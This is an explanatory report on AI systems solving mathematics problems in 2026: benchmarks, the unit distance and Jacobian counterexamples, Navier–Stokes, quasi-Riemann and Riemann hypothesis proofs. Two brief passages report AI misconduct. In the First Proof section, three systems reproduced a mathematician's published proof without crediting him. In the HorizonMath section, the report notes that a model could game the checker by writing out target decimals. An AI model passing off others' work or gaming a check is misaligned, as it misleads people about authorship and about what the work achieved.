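Epoch AI runs each new leading model four times on every problem, and counts a solution once a mathematician has confirmed it. It then retires the problem, because solving it again would no longer be a discovery. As a result, the benchmark has no percentage scores, and later models aren't tested on problems that earlier ones solved. This makes it a poor way to compare two models, though it can show how much AI as a whole has added to mathematics.

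Anyone can buy access to the checking programs, and in July OpenAI was the only buyer. The programs contain no solutions, so buyers can't get any from them. But a buyer can privately test as many candidate answers as it likes, and outsiders would not learn about the failures. Epoch AI's own runs use a fixed number of attempts, so they are a better guide to success rates than a company's announcement that it has solved one of the problems.

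Experts also have to read the solutions to tell what kind of advance they represent, because a checking program can't detect whether a solution develops new theory. In July, Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques. It hopes the benchmark will reveal when a system develops new theory to solve a problem.

HorizonMath, a benchmark of 101 problems, works in a similar way. Some of its problems ask for a better solution to an optimisation problem or for an object not known to exist. Others ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only approximate, to many decimal places. The checking program accepts a formula if its value matches those decimals. A model could pass by just writing out the decimals, so a language model screens the answers for tricks like that. Matching the decimals does not prove a formula correct, and HorizonMath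 describes accepted formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven".

### A random sample of new conjectures

Bloom and Epoch AI chose problems because they were interesting. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) instead took one conjecture from each of 200 recent mathematics preprints chosen at random. The conjectures went first to GPT-5.6 Sol. Those it left unresolved went to a stronger version of Sol, and those still unresolved went to GPT-6 Astra Pro.

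The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Fresh copies of the same models reviewed these answers and passed 84 per cent of them, leaving apparent solutions to a little over half of the 200. No expert checked the answers, so the true rate could be much lower. The first model's attempt typically cost about a dollar, and each later one less than two dollars.

Many of the answers were also slight. A model classified about 60 per cent of the counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning that any specialist would think to try them. Some worked only because the conjecture was loosely worded, such as a graph with a single point and the trivial group, which has only one element. Jenne and colleagues suspect that whoever made these conjectures meant to exclude such cases. The counterexamples from the last round usually took more work, after the easy ones had gone.

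The contrast with Bloom's list is still striking. Most of these conjectures were only months old, so few people besides their authors can have tried them. A system that answers half of them for a few dollars each could be very useful to mathematicians, who would at least find out which conjectures needed rewording. That success rate would not show that the system could answer half of the questions a field has worked on for decades.

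### First Proof and problems with known answers

First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so each one is known to have a solution. In the second round, each had a human proof of at most eight pages. But using solved problems also means the benchmark can't contain anything as hard as the problems that nobody has solved.

In the informal first round, in February 2026, companies ran their own systems and nobody officially graded the results. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least five of the company's ten proofs were probably correct. OpenAI had at first thought a sixth was correct too. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts, so it is hard to say how much of the result was the model's own work.

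*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes much stricter conditions for the second round. The organisers ran four systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help, then sent the proofs to the referees for blind review. They had also tried the problems beforehand on several leading models, for up to 30 minutes each, and the models had solved none of the ten. The test was therefore somewhat harder than a random selection of research questions would have been.

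At least one of the four systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, meaning its proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best system was ProofCouncil, which academics built around OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with a score that Scientific American puts at six or seven. It cost about $3,200 to run, compared with $117 for GPT-5.5 Pro on its own.

The mathematicians who contributed the problems had estimated their difficulty in advance, but the time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether an AI system could solve it. Larry Guth of MIT thought Problem 4, a question in geometry, had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time. No system made substantial progress on it. Problem 5, on equations with random noise, had taken three specialists with complementary skills four to five weeks, and one system solved it by a new method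 that impressed the referees.

Problem 2 was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz of Brown University had spent about four years, on and off, trying to prove. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his published proof could adapt it fairly quickly. Three of the systems adapted his proof, and none gave him proper credit. One followed parts of his paper line by line, even using the same letters as labels, without citing it. The proofs passed because the mathematics was correct, but Abouzaid and colleagues say that referees would have flagged such a proof for plagiarism if a person had submitted it.

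An answer could also pass without fully solving the problem. Problem 3 is to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. Apart from special cases, the human authors could prove it only for p up to 10<sup>−46</sup>, and they suspect that settling the full range may be about as hard as a famous conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil missed their main idea but proved the inequality for a different collection of values, some of them apparently new. All three referees recommended minor revisions.

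Referees don't always agree, either. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused the second round's proofs to test automatic checkers. It excluded the weakest system's proofs and every proof on which the referees disagreed, which left only 16 of roughly 30. Lean would have given a definite verdict on each proof, but several of the problems come from fields that are hard to formalize in it.

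First Proof (2026) published its third-round results on 14 October. ProofCouncil, now built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888, and Astra on its own solved seven for $36. A system based on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and run, solved none. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second round. Part of that gain could come from the choice of problems, since each round used different ones and the new ones had human proofs of up to 12 pages.

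Astra solved 70 per cent of First Proof's problems at under $4 each, about a month after its pre-release version had solved 3 per cent of Bloom's at up to $300 each. Some of this gap comes from the grading, because First Proof accepts proofs in ordinary prose and allows minor errors, but most of it is probably due to the problems themselves. A few people had solved each First Proof question within months at most, while a whole field had failed for decades to solve many of Bloom's.

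## Unit distances and other well-known conjectures settled by August 2026

The unit distance problem, the most famous Erdős problem that AI has solved, is not on Bloom's list of 68, because an OpenAI model had settled it three months before he drew up the list. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

### Erdős's grid and his conjecture

If you space n points one unit apart along a line, you get n − 1 pairs at unit distance. A square grid gives about 2n. Erdős noticed that a grid gives more pairs if you shrink it until some longer distance, one that occurs in many directions, becomes the unit. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) gives the example of a 23-by-23 grid. At the ordinary spacing, its 529 points form 1,012 unit pairs. If you shrink it until a knight's move in chess is one unit long, they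 form 1,848.

Larger grids contain distances that occur in even more directions. Erdős used this to reach n<sup>1 + c/log log n</sup> pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, every arrangement of enough points has fewer than n<sup>1.001</sup> pairs. The best upper limit proved so far, from 1984, is much higher, at about n<sup>4/3</sup>. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised it to $500.

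OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems when the model disproved the conjecture (OpenAI, 2026). *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) reports that Lijie Chen used the model to find the proof and that Sellke and Sawhney checked it.

### How number theory enters

The counterexample generalises Erdős's grid. The simplified version by Alon and colleagues works roughly as follows:

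1. Treat the points as complex numbers. The points of a grid are then the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. To get many unit distances, you need many steps of the same length in different directions.
2. Find the steps by factorising. Some primes split into two factors among the Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of each gives, for example, 4 + 7i or 8 − i, which both have length √65. Each further prime doubles the number of choices but makes the steps longer, so the grid needs more points. This is why Erdős's gain fades.
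3. Replace the Gaussian integers with the integers of a larger number field, a number system made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. The degree of a field measures how large it is. In a suitable field, a single prime (Alon and colleagues use 101) splits into as many factors as the degree. You can then keep the prime fixed and raise the degree, and the number of steps grows exponentially.
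4. Choose a finite set of points. The integers of such a field are packed infinitely densely in the plane, but each has a set of related numbers called conjugates. If you use these as coordinates, you get a well-spaced lattice in a space of many dimensions. Take the lattice points in a bounded region and project them onto the plane. The fields are of a special type in which a step of length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them, so it can't take a point far outside the region.
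5. Make sure that suitable fields exist. As the degree rises, the lattice could become too sparse, or too few of the choices of factors could correspond to actual numbers in the field. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich's work on infinite towers of fields provides an endless supply in which neither loss cancels the gain.

The number of points, n, and the number of pairs at unit distance both grow exponentially with the degree, but the number of pairs grows faster. So for some fixed δ > 0, there are more than n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs for arbitrarily large n, which contradicts the conjecture.

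Most of these ingredients were already in the literature. The new step was to let the degree grow. Sawin explains in the companion paper that people had missed it because the calculation for any single field only gives Erdős's bound again, so there was no sign that a sequence of fields would help.

The AI's proof didn't give a value for δ. Sawin simplified it by using one prime instead of many, and the companion paper's version gives a δ of about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. With an exponent that close to 1, n<sup>1+δ</sup> doesn't exceed the 2n of an ordinary grid until n has more than 10<sup>36</sup> digits. Sawin then tightened every step and raised δ to 0.014. Emmerich, who is not a specialist in algebraic number theory, reached 0.0152 with a computer search that took less than ten minutes, and he reports that others had passed 0.036 by June.

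### The companion paper's verdicts

Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, but he also said that he lacked the background to assess its number theory in detail. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who was better placed to judge, would have accepted it for any journal. He had once tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Litt called the paper the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself.

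Noga Alon of Princeton believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But Bloom suspects that most of them were trying to prove the conjecture. He writes that to find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, expect larger number fields to help, and know the relevant class field theory. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the expertise of the paper's nine authors would have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time, if given a reason to look for one.

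Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians might soon be obsolete, and was relieved to learn the next day that it was a disproof. He found it easier to imagine a model finding a counterexample without deep insight than a proof.

He also proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the list might begin with "look for a counterexample" and later suggest a sequence of fields of increasing degree. Gowers guesses the full list would be fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related problem, on how many different distances n points must determine, would have needed a much longer one. This measure has the advantage of not depending on how many people had tried a problem,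 but nobody has yet defined it precisely, and Gowers admits he is "speculating wildly".

Arul Shankar wrote that current models are capable of "original ingenious ideas", but OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything "fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

### The sum-product conjecture

The counterexample led to other results within days, most prominently the disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Erdős conjectured that no set with substantially fewer different sums than the maximum could also have substantially fewer different products. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to n have few sums but many products, and the first n powers of 2 have few products but many sums.

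Multiplying every member of a run of whole numbers by every member of a short list of powers combines the two types, but it doesn't give a counterexample because powers spread out too quickly. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, used the same construction in fields of large degree, but replaced the powers with units, which are integers of the field whose reciprocals are also integers of the field. Units are much more plentiful than powers, so the set has fewer products than the conjecture allows without having too many sums.

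The unit distance result gave Bloom and colleagues the idea of using fields of large degree to disprove the sum-product conjecture, but they found almost all of the proof themselves. They discussed ideas with GPT-5.5 Pro early on, and it suggested one short lemma that replaced a more complicated result. In July, *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reported that an agent using the same model could disprove the conjecture by itself. By then, anyone giving the agent the problem could know that the conjecture was false, which was a large part of what mathematicians had been missing.

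OpenAI lists four other papers that built on the unit distance result. One is about how long a computer needs to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart. The AI result has therefore already been useful to other researchers, unlike most earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

### The Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026, Alpöge posted on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to him, and Claude Fable 5 had worked on the counterexample during that day's football World Cup final.

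The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to a new position using only addition, subtraction and multiplication of its coordinates. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squashes the space around a point. If the determinant isn't zero there, the map is reversible near that point. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map must be reversible as a whole if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The Fields medallist Stephen Smale put the conjecture on his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

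Alpöge's counterexample fitted into his post. It moves the point (x, y, z) to a new point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. You can check this by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies the counterexample in a proof-checking system other than Lean.

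The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was much harder to find than to check. In a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao notes that more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, far more than the number of coefficients one can choose, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

He also explains where the counterexample comes from. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs give the same product. But if the two factors have no root in common and you change the cubic only slightly, you can still tell which root belongs to which factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible near each such pair but not overall. The rest of the work is to restrict multiplication to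 a set of pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why this is possible.

Specialists disagreed about how significant the result was. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London said it was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role so far. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University was less impressed, calling it "exactly the kind of thing" he would expect AI to be able to do, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*. He thought a proof of the conjecture would have been a much bigger deal. Mathew told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, that one could check the answer but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

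People supplied much of that story within days. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes an infinite family of counterexamples that appeared on 20 July and a geometric explanation that followed on 23 July. Gao then constructed new kinds of counterexample in higher dimensions, with help from Claude Fable 5 on the proofs. Refuting the Jacobian conjecture also refutes other conjectures that mathematicians had shown to be equivalent to it, including one by Wenhua Zhao. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) gives explicit counterexamples to Zhao's conjecture. The two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture is still open.

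### OpenAI's ten results

The results that OpenAI announced on 1 August covered a much wider range of mathematics:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | Lower ceilings on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space |
| Error-correcting codes | Exponentially better limits on the size of a code |
| Group theory | Non-sofic groups exist |
| Operator algebras | Connes's rigidity conjecture is false |
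| Arithmetic circuits | New minimum sizes for circuits and formulas that compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant |
| Quantum complexity | Parallel repetition works for all two-player quantum games |
| Lattice problems | Finding even an approximately closest lattice point is hard |
| Convex geometry | The maximum volume in Ehrhart's conjecture, in every dimension |
| Ramsey theory | A new lower bound that resolves Problem 183 |
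| Extremal graph theory | Problems 146 and 180 resolved |

A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of shuffling a pack of cards. Roughly speaking, a group is sofic if shuffles of large enough finite packs can imitate any finite part of it almost perfectly. Mathematicians have proved several general conjectures only for sofic groups, so it matters whether non-sofic groups exist. OpenAI calls this a central question in group theory. Yuen was struck by how easy the model's non-sofic group was to describe. Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol later also proved that non-sofic groups exist.

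Yuen's own problem concerns games in which a referee asks two cooperating players a question each, and they must answer without communicating. If even the best strategy sometimes loses, the players' chance of winning n copies of the game at once should fall quickly as n grows. This is hard to prove because they can coordinate their answers across the copies. Ran Raz proved that the chance falls exponentially for ordinary players. For players who share entangled quantum particles, Yuen proved in 2016 only that it falls at least as fast as an inverse power of n. When n is 100, 1/n is 1 per cent, while an exponential such as 0.9<sup>n</sup> is less than 0.003 per cent. OpenAI's model proved that the chance falls exponentially for quantum players too.

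Yuen was pleased that the proof started where his own paper had stopped. It continued with techniques he thought operator theorists and functional analysts probably already knew between them. He presumed the proof was correct because there was a Lean version, but the day after the announcement he still didn't understand why anyone would have thought of this approach. He complained that the paper dwelt on routine preparation, then introduced its crucial step deep in the text as if it were obvious. He loved the problem but did not consider it "anywhere close to" the most important in quantum information theory.

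Problem 146, like Problem 571, is about how many edges a graph with n points can have without containing some smaller, two-colourable graph. The smaller graph must be one you can build by adding one point at a time and joining it to at most r of the earlier points. Erdős and Simonovits conjectured that the maximum number of edges is then at most about n<sup>2−1/r</sup>. When r is 1, the smaller graphs are trees or collections of trees, and the maximum is proportional to n. The problem becomes difficult when r is 2. OpenAI announced that its model had resolved the problem, but didn't say in the announcement whether the conjecture was true.

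Problem 183 extends a familiar puzzle. If you join every pair of six points with a red or blue line, you always get a triangle of a single colour. With more colours, you need more points to guarantee such a triangle, and OpenAI's model proved that the number needed grows faster than any exponential function of the number of colours.

Reactions to the whole set were favourable but measured. Litt called it "a big deal", according to thezvi. Lichtman denied that it was the most important day in the history of mathematics, but thought such a day might be near. The computer scientist Senén Barro, in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, judged some of the ten highly significant in their fields, but said that they varied in difficulty and were not yet revolutionary.

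### What was left of the long-tail view

On 16 April 2026, Bloom published a list of his top ten Erdős problems, including the unit distance problem, because he was tired of people assuming that all of Erdős's questions were trivial and that nobody had tried to answer them. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually, but not within about a month. He later called the solutions to Problems 90, 146 and 183 a watershed. His judgment is especially credible because he had been one of the main critics of the earlier counts and knew how much work had gone into each problem.

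These three solutions and the Jacobian counterexample refute the strongest version of the long-tail view, that AI could solve only problems that hardly anyone had tried. The weaker claim, that most of the problems AI had solved were neglected, could still be true because a few famous exceptions barely change the totals.

A subtler version of the neglect argument also remains plausible. OpenAI chose problems on which nobody had made progress for at least ten years, which could mean that they were very hard or that people had given up on them. Yuen had always intended to return to his problem, but its main question had stayed open since 2016. An anonymous insider whom thezvi quotes joked that AI results in other fields look like the end of mathematics, while in one's own field the AI has merely beaten "dan", the only person who had seriously tried the problem in the last decade. Even on the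 unit distance problem, which many people had tried, very little effort had gone into the direction that succeeded.

The relief Gowers felt in May is harder to justify after August. The results on the unit distance, sum-product, Jacobian and Connes conjectures were all counterexamples, but the quantum repetition theorem is a proof that covers every two-player game, which is closer to the kind of result he had found alarming. Even in May, he was betting that AI would soon solve many problems that people would struggle to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

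## Riemann, Navier–Stokes and other central problems

When OpenAI announced its ten results in August 2026, its model could not yet solve any of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, of which people had solved only one. Within six weeks a newer OpenAI model had solved a second, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Nobody disputes that these problems and the Unique Games Conjecture are important. It is less clear exactly what the proofs establish and how much of the work people had already done.

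### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers and meteorologists use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. They treat a fluid as continuous instead of as a collection of molecules. The Millennium problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a singularity would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

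Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth out the fluid's motion, and experts long expected it to prevent singularities. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The official version of the problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, has four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats in every direction (B). Under statements C and D, singularities can occur in those two spaces, but a smooth outside force is allowed.

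OpenAI's model proved C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex under a smooth outside force. The vortex spirals inwards and stretches out, shrinking as it speeds up so that its energy stays finite. Near the singularity, the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity all become enormous. They have to cancel almost exactly, because what remains is the outside force, which has to stay smooth.

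A and B allow no force, so C and D are not their opposites. OpenAI's result left open whether an unforced fluid would always stay smooth. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that many mathematicians regard the unforced question as the real one.

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had released related results, which they had obtained with models from several companies. The most important concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. They proved that an Euler flow can develop a singularity under a smooth force. Their strategy came from Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains it roughly as follows:

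1. Start with a smooth flow and the force that produces it.
2. Add a much finer ripple that emerges shortly before the time chosen for the singularity. Design it so that the combined flow nearly obeys the equations by itself and needs very little extra force.
3. Repeat with finer and finer ripples. The flow becomes more singular each time, but the extra forces are so small that their total can stay smooth.

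By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but the total force was rough. The missing step was to make the force smooth, which both AI-assisted groups seem to have done.

OpenAI's agents had meanwhile solved the unforced Euler problem, as a warm-up for Navier–Stokes. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster went on to the unforced version of Navier–Stokes. This gives four separate results:

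| Equations | With a smooth force | With no force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler (no viscosity) | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 7 September | OpenAI, 8 September; readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, 20 November |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, 8 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November |

Tao writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the unforced Navier–Stokes proof followed one of the routes that experts expected. The researchers, using AI heavily, numerically built an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof has a Lean version, but according to Faisal, the numerical calculation behind it was still unreleased the next day.

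OpenAI's account of its run is unusually detailed. The company began on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It gave different statements of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of AI agents, with some trying to prove A or B and others C or D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. About 100 of them solved the unforced Euler problem in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, more than the $1 million prize.

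OpenAI does not describe its staff giving any mathematical hints, but they did steer the search. They decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes and used the company's Codex software to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

The rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had not solved a Millennium problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Bubeck denied that their work had influenced OpenAI's. He said the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, though its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before they released it, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped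 improve its models.

Either way, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the strategy, and the agents could look it up. Fefferman, who was thrilled by the solution, called those two the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. The AI system's contribution was to complete, in less than four days, a programme that very few people were pursuing. Quanta Magazine judged the result the most important proof that AI had produced up to then, "by a significant margin", but noted that it has no immediate practical use.

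### No zeros above 7/8

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number as input and gives another as output. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the inputs for which the output is zero all have a real part between 0 and 1. A simple formula predicts roughly how many primes there are below any number x, and each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in that prediction. The larger the zero's real part, the faster the wave grows. The hypothesis is that every one of these zeros has real part exactly 1/2, which would keep the error as small as it can be.

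Until October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at the strip's edge that gets narrower further up, so they couldn't prove that the error was below even x<sup>0.999</sup> for all large x. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, one of the results that OpenAI released on 6 October, is that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros' real parts are symmetrical about 1/2, none is below 1/8 either, so the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip.

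The error in the count of primes is therefore at most about x<sup>7/8</sup>. There are about 5 × 10<sup>77</sup> primes below 10<sup>80</sup>. If you ignore smaller factors, the new theorem limits the error in that count to around 10<sup>70</sup>, and the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to around 10<sup>40</sup>.

The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and are used to study primes of a particular type, such as those ending in 7. It rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of these functions very close to 1 that number theorists had to allow for in their proofs for decades. Leech and colleagues consider that a major result in its own right.

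The proof is 199 pages long and has a Lean version. It introduces a new sieve, a technique for isolating primes, and its stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Some of those ideas came from Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University. OpenAI says its standard procedure did not produce this result. Leech and colleagues infer that the result needed far more computing than the others in the release.

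Calegari wrote that "no one ever imagined" anybody would prove the weaker statement, quasi-RH, without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Lichtman called the result the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". Radziwiłł explained that it matters so much because "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow from quasi-RH". These judgements are more reliable than most first reactions, because Radziwiłł, Dunn and other specialists had already started working through the proof.

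The practical benefits are small. For example, a well-known method of testing whether a number is prime no longer needs random choices, but the random version was already fast.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Another proof in the October release settled the most important conjecture about approximation, the study of how close a fast algorithm can get to the best answer. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns the problem of giving every point in a network a label from a fixed list. Each link has a rule that matches the labels at its two ends, so the label at one end determines the only acceptable label at the other.

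If you can obey every rule, the problem is easy. You guess the label of one point, follow the links to get all the others, and try another guess if you reach a contradiction. This stops working if you have to break even a few rules, because you don't know which ones. The conjecture is that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which you can obey 99 per cent of the rules from networks in which you can't obey even 1 per cent, and that the same holds for percentages as close to 100 and 0 as you like.

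This matters because computer scientists have shown that many other problems are at least as hard. One is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. Earlier theorems showed only that guaranteeing more than about 94.1 per cent was NP-hard, so a different fast algorithm might have guaranteed more than 87.8 per cent. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that no fast algorithm can, unless every NP-hard problem has a fast solution.

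The conjecture had received intense attention, and experts disagreed about whether it was true. In 2018, Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of a weaker version, in which you can obey about half of the rules instead of nearly all of them. OpenAI's model proved the full conjecture and wrote the proof in Lean.

Moshkovitz said that the Unique Games proof uses a completely new construction, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. In a hardness proof, the construction is the method for turning any instance of a known hard problem into a network of rules, and finding one that works is usually the main difficulty. Her comment matters because Epoch AI had judged in July that even the most impressive AI results applied known techniques, and Dunn's description of the quasi-Riemann proof fits that judgement. If her reading holds up, the Unique Games proof is the best counterexample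 so far. But she was reacting early to a proof that hardly anyone had had time to study.

The October release contained several results of this stature. Leech and colleagues count at least three at "Fields Medal level". Alex Kontorovich, the mathematics chair at Rutgers University, said one of the proofs would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" if a human had found it, according to The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026).

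### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of the same statement for all Dirichlet L-functions. He had worked on it with an internal version of Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, with no paper. A text version existed but was too long to publish, at more than 250,000 pages, according to the Chinese science news site 科学网's *"AI攻克黎曼猜想"获Lean数学社区认证* (2026).

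Other people confirmed the proof within about a day. Checking that the Lean statement matched the original problem was easy because Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that two independent tools found Alpöge's theorem to be identical to that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several separately written programs checked the proof. Two of those programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

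The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny and wide acceptance.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps:

1. Take a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x and subtract its expected value. The hard part is to show that suitable combinations of these sums stay below roughly x<sup>1/2</sup>. This doesn't have to hold for every x, only throughout long stretches, such as from 10,000 to a million, that occur arbitrarily far out.
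2. A zero with real part above 1/2 would add a wave that grows faster than x<sup>1/2</sup>. The crests of the wave would eventually break through the ceiling, so there can be no such zero.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about 1/2, so there are none with a smaller real part either. They must all lie on the line.

The idea for the first step comes from an analogous problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Mathematicians proved that version long ago, and around 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, he constructed a function that has a zero repeated many times at every solution, just as x<sup>5</sup> has a zero repeated five times at x = 0. A function of limited size can have only so many zeros, counted with their repetitions, so there can't be too many solutions.

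You check for repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof imitates the repetitions with theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. It applies them in a chain of about √x links for a sum over the primes up to x, so when x is a trillion, the chain has about a million links. The proof uses a huge range of existing theory to control the chain. Tao's first impression was that it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry.

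The original size of the proof was a poor guide to its difficulty. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, reports that a rewritten version appeared on 25 November with 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of the original length. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide, which leaves thirteen necessary claims unproved. Baiying Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, then gave a full proof of more than 550 pages in ordinary mathematical language. It relies only on published results and never refers to the Lean code. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, offers a much shorter derivation but doesn't prove one of the arithmetic bounds it needs.

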